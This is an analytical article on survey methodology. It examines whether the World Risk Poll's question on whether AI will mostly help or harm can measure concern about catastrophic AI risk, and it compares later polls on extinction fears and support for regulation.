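For the United States, the margin of error on the gap between "help" and "harm" is 1.96 × √(1.53 × 0.6596 / 1,005), or about 6.2 points. The true gap could be anywhere from an eight-point lead for harm to a four-point lead for help, so we can't tell from the poll whether Americans leaned either way.

The difference between two countries' scores has a wider margin of error than a single country's score, because both samples contribute error. South Korea's net score was six points above Japan's, which is within the 7.6-point margin for that difference. South Korea may therefore not have been the most optimistic country in the poll, even if translation and telephone interviews had worked perfectly in both countries.

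The published margins of error are too small for countries surveyed face to face. Interviewers there visit clusters of about ten households, and neighbours tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten spread across the country. The Foundation's country figures don't account for this. In its worked illustration, with ten interviews per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' answers, clustering multiplies the variance by 1.9. That would widen Kenya's margin from 3.7 points to 5.1 for a single percentage, and to about nine points for the gap between help and harm. Kenya's lead for harm was at least 32 points, which is still well outside that margin.

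## What can the question say about catastrophic or long-term AI risk?

Even in Kenya, where "mostly harm" had a large lead over "mostly help", the answers don't show how much harm people expected or what kind. Nor do they show how many people worried about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone could reasonably answer "mostly help" while fearing such a catastrophe, or "mostly harm" without ever having thought of one.

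### What the words cover

To choose between "mostly help" and "mostly harm", respondents have to weigh AI's good effects against its bad ones. Suppose a woman in 2021 saw a 90% chance that AI would bring her country large benefits and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone there. If she took "mostly" to mean the likelier outcome, she would answer "mostly help". Her neighbour, who expected AI to destroy a lot of jobs but feared nothing worse, would answer "mostly harm". An analyst who used "mostly harm" answers to measure fear of catastrophe would therefore count the neighbour but not the woman.

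She might instead weigh each outcome by how good or bad it would be. If the benefits have value *B* and the catastrophe does harm *L*, in the same units, the expected result is 0.9*B* − 0.1*L*, which is negative whenever *L* is more than nine times *B*. Most people would think the death of everyone in the country at least that bad, so on this reading she should answer "mostly harm". The interviewer's script didn't specify which reading was right, so two people with identical beliefs could give opposite answers. In 2021, 39% of respondents answered "mostly help", but that figure can't show whether all of them saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe or none did.

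Respondents could count human extinction as harm to "people in this country", but the phrase points them towards national concerns such as jobs and leaves out disasters that happen only elsewhere. Some people answer differently when asked about humanity. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports a survey in which 2,000 British adults judged separate statements about the UK and humanity. Among women, 23% agreed that AI is positive for the UK and 34% disagreed, while 18% agreed that it is positive for humanity and 44% disagreed.

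The 20-year limit excludes anything after 2041 for people interviewed in 2021. A respondent who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2060 had no reason to count that in their answer. The question also didn't cover future generations, and many people who worry about extinction think it would be so bad in large part because those generations would never exist.

The question doesn't specify how severe the harm would be or what would cause it, so people worried about a biased loan decision, a lost job or the end of humanity would all give the same answer. People who worry about harm to humanity as a whole also differ over its likely source. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

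In its report on the 2021 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation interpreted harm from AI chiefly as biased decisions and discrimination. There is some evidence for this, since in 16 countries people who had experienced discrimination were at least ten percentage points more likely than others to expect harm. But people who have been treated unfairly may expect less good from any new technology, and Gallup did not ask respondents what harm they had in mind. Without that information, the answers cannot be interpreted as fear of extinction either.

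### The climate question

The same questionnaire included a question about climate change that was better suited to measuring severity. According to the question list from Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked in all four waves whether climate change was a "very serious threat", a "somewhat serious threat" or "not a threat at all". The question covered the same country and 20-year period as the AI question.

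If Gallup had asked about AI this way, the woman in the example could have called it a very serious threat without denying its likely benefits. But her neighbour could have given the same answer out of worry about jobs, so a scale of seriousness would not have isolated fear of catastrophe. It would also have missed optimism, because it leaves out benefits. The two questions would work best together, and Gallup would have to ask everyone both. If it asked only people who answered "mostly harm" to rate the threat, it would again miss the woman's concern.

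Respondents could also mention AI themselves when Gallup asked them to name the greatest risk to their safety. But that question was about daily life, and the published list has a single code for all risks from the internet and technology.

### What direct questions find

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about AI's overall effect and the risk of extinction. It estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm, 31% more harm than good and 19% an even balance. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, while 22% thought this likely within 50 years.

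These percentages limit how far the two beliefs can overlap. Of the 31% who expected more harm, at least 22 percentage points must be people who did not think extinction within 10 years was even moderately likely. For extinction within 50 years, the minimum is 9 points. Some people who thought extinction was at least moderately likely may have expected more good than harm.

Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry was linked more strongly to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. It suggested that lost jobs may be easier to imagine than extinction, or that the good-or-harm question may capture everything people dislike about AI. The second explanation would apply equally to the World Risk Poll's question.

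The World Risk Poll's description of AI may still have made people think of frightening machines. A few months before the Rethink Priorities survey, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities thought this description might make people imagine hostile AI, though the low figure may also reflect Monmouth's shorter list of answers, from which 46% chose an even balance. The World Risk Poll described AI in much the same way, so some "harm" answers may well have been about robots turning on people.

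Newer surveys ask about extinction directly, and their results differ widely. Three of them are by the polling company YouGov. The first, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction. Another surveyed 1,287 British adults in December 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a third, for Yahoo News. The Australian pollster Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 adults by text message. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 American voters, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll.

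| Source | Country and date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | United States, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |
| SmarterArticles | United States, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Roy Morgan | Australia, October 2025 | Whether AI poses a risk of extinction within 20 years | 25% yes |
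| YouGov | United Kingdom, December 2025 | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% concerned |
| Jain | United States, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune | United States, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | United States, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

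The American figures range from 16% to 73% within just over a year. Much of that range must come from differences between the questions. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe would surely say they are concerned, but they might not call it likely, and they might think nuclear war is more likely.

Some of the rise may be real, since the September polls followed widely reported warnings from AI researchers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). The World Risk Poll's answers are too old to show any of this.

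People can also be concerned about human survival and still view AI favourably. In the Quinnipiac survey, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 73% were concerned about human survival. Because those figures add up to 107%, at least 7% of adults, or about a fifth of the optimists, held both views. The actual share is probably higher. Many people also view AI unfavourably without considering it a likely cause of extinction. In August 2025, 36% of Americans told YouGov that AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits. At least 20% of Americans held that view and did not pick AI as a likely cause of extinction.

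Outside the United States, the best comparison is a 2025 YouGov survey that asked people in nine Western countries for up to three likely causes of extinction. Depending on the country, between 9% and 16% chose AI, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. The research firm Public First surveyed a wider range of countries, with more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists loss of human control among the most common worries, along with lost jobs and misuse. Yet views of AI's effect on society ranged from strongly positive in Nigeria to most negative in the United States and Canada. A country's overall view of AI's effect on society is therefore a poor guide to whether its people worry about losing control.

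### How prompting changes the answer

People are much less likely to name AI themselves than to choose it from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI.

More people chose AI from the list than wrote it down, even though people choosing from the list seem to have picked only about two answers, while most people who wrote their own gave three. Picking fewer answers should have made the percentages from the list lower, as it did for climate change, which 38% chose from the list and 58% wrote down. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the AI result. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody suggests it, or they may think of it but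 leave it out for fear of looking silly.

A question about AI alone draws more attention to it than a list of threats does. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. At about the same time, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI. Neither figure is the true level of concern, because a person can be uneasy about AI and still think war is more dangerous.

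The World Risk Poll prompted people to think about AI but not about extinction, so its "harm" answers are closer to whatever came to mind first. For most people, that was probably something more ordinary. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, a British survey from 2023, 50% said AI first made them think of everyday matters such as jobs and society, while 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival. Extinction was in the news at the time, so the share who thought of it first was probably lower in 2021.

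Another weakness of direct questions is that people handle small probabilities badly. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Few people have practice telling a 1% risk from a 15% risk, though the difference matters a great deal here. Simpler answer options avoid this problem but are less precise. In Roy Morgan's Australian poll, someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain could both truthfully answer that AI presents a risk of extinction.

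It is also unclear how seriously people mean these answers. In the survey Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their two most important issues. They may have thought politicians could do nothing about it, or they may have been agreeing with an idea they had hardly considered before, which is the kind of pseudo-opinion that Rethink Priorities warned about in 2023.

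### Harm and support for regulation

A "mostly harm" answer doesn't show what a person wants governments to do. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 46% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society, but 75% wanted more regulation of it. At least 29% of adults therefore wanted more regulation without expecting negative effects. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* similarly reports that 70% of people across many countries thought regulation necessary, although half of those in emerging economies expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

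Views on a pause are more closely related to expectations of harm. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported pausing some AI research and 25% opposed it, and people who expected more harm were more likely to support it. But the relationship is still too weak for one answer to replace the other. In the 2026 Quinnipiac survey, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow AI development, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

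### The case for one broad question

Lloyd's Register Foundation built the World Risk Poll to study safety in everyday life, not catastrophic risk. The long interview also covered food, water, crime, traffic and work, which left only a few seconds for AI. A single question about help and harm is quick to ask. It also allows for benefits, which a question about extinction leaves out, and it doesn't suggest a particular disaster to the respondent.

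That last advantage was greatest in places where people knew little about AI. A question about extinction would have introduced many respondents to both AI and the idea that it might kill them, making their answers even harder to interpret than the ones Gallup got.

The poll also reached people whom other researchers had mostly ignored, so for many of the countries it covered, even a crude measure was much better than none. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on public attitudes, drawing on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. The review concentrated on North America and Europe and described the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys.

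The newer surveys described here that asked about extinction or loss of control did not take place in Eastern Africa, the region where people were most likely to expect harm from AI in 2021.
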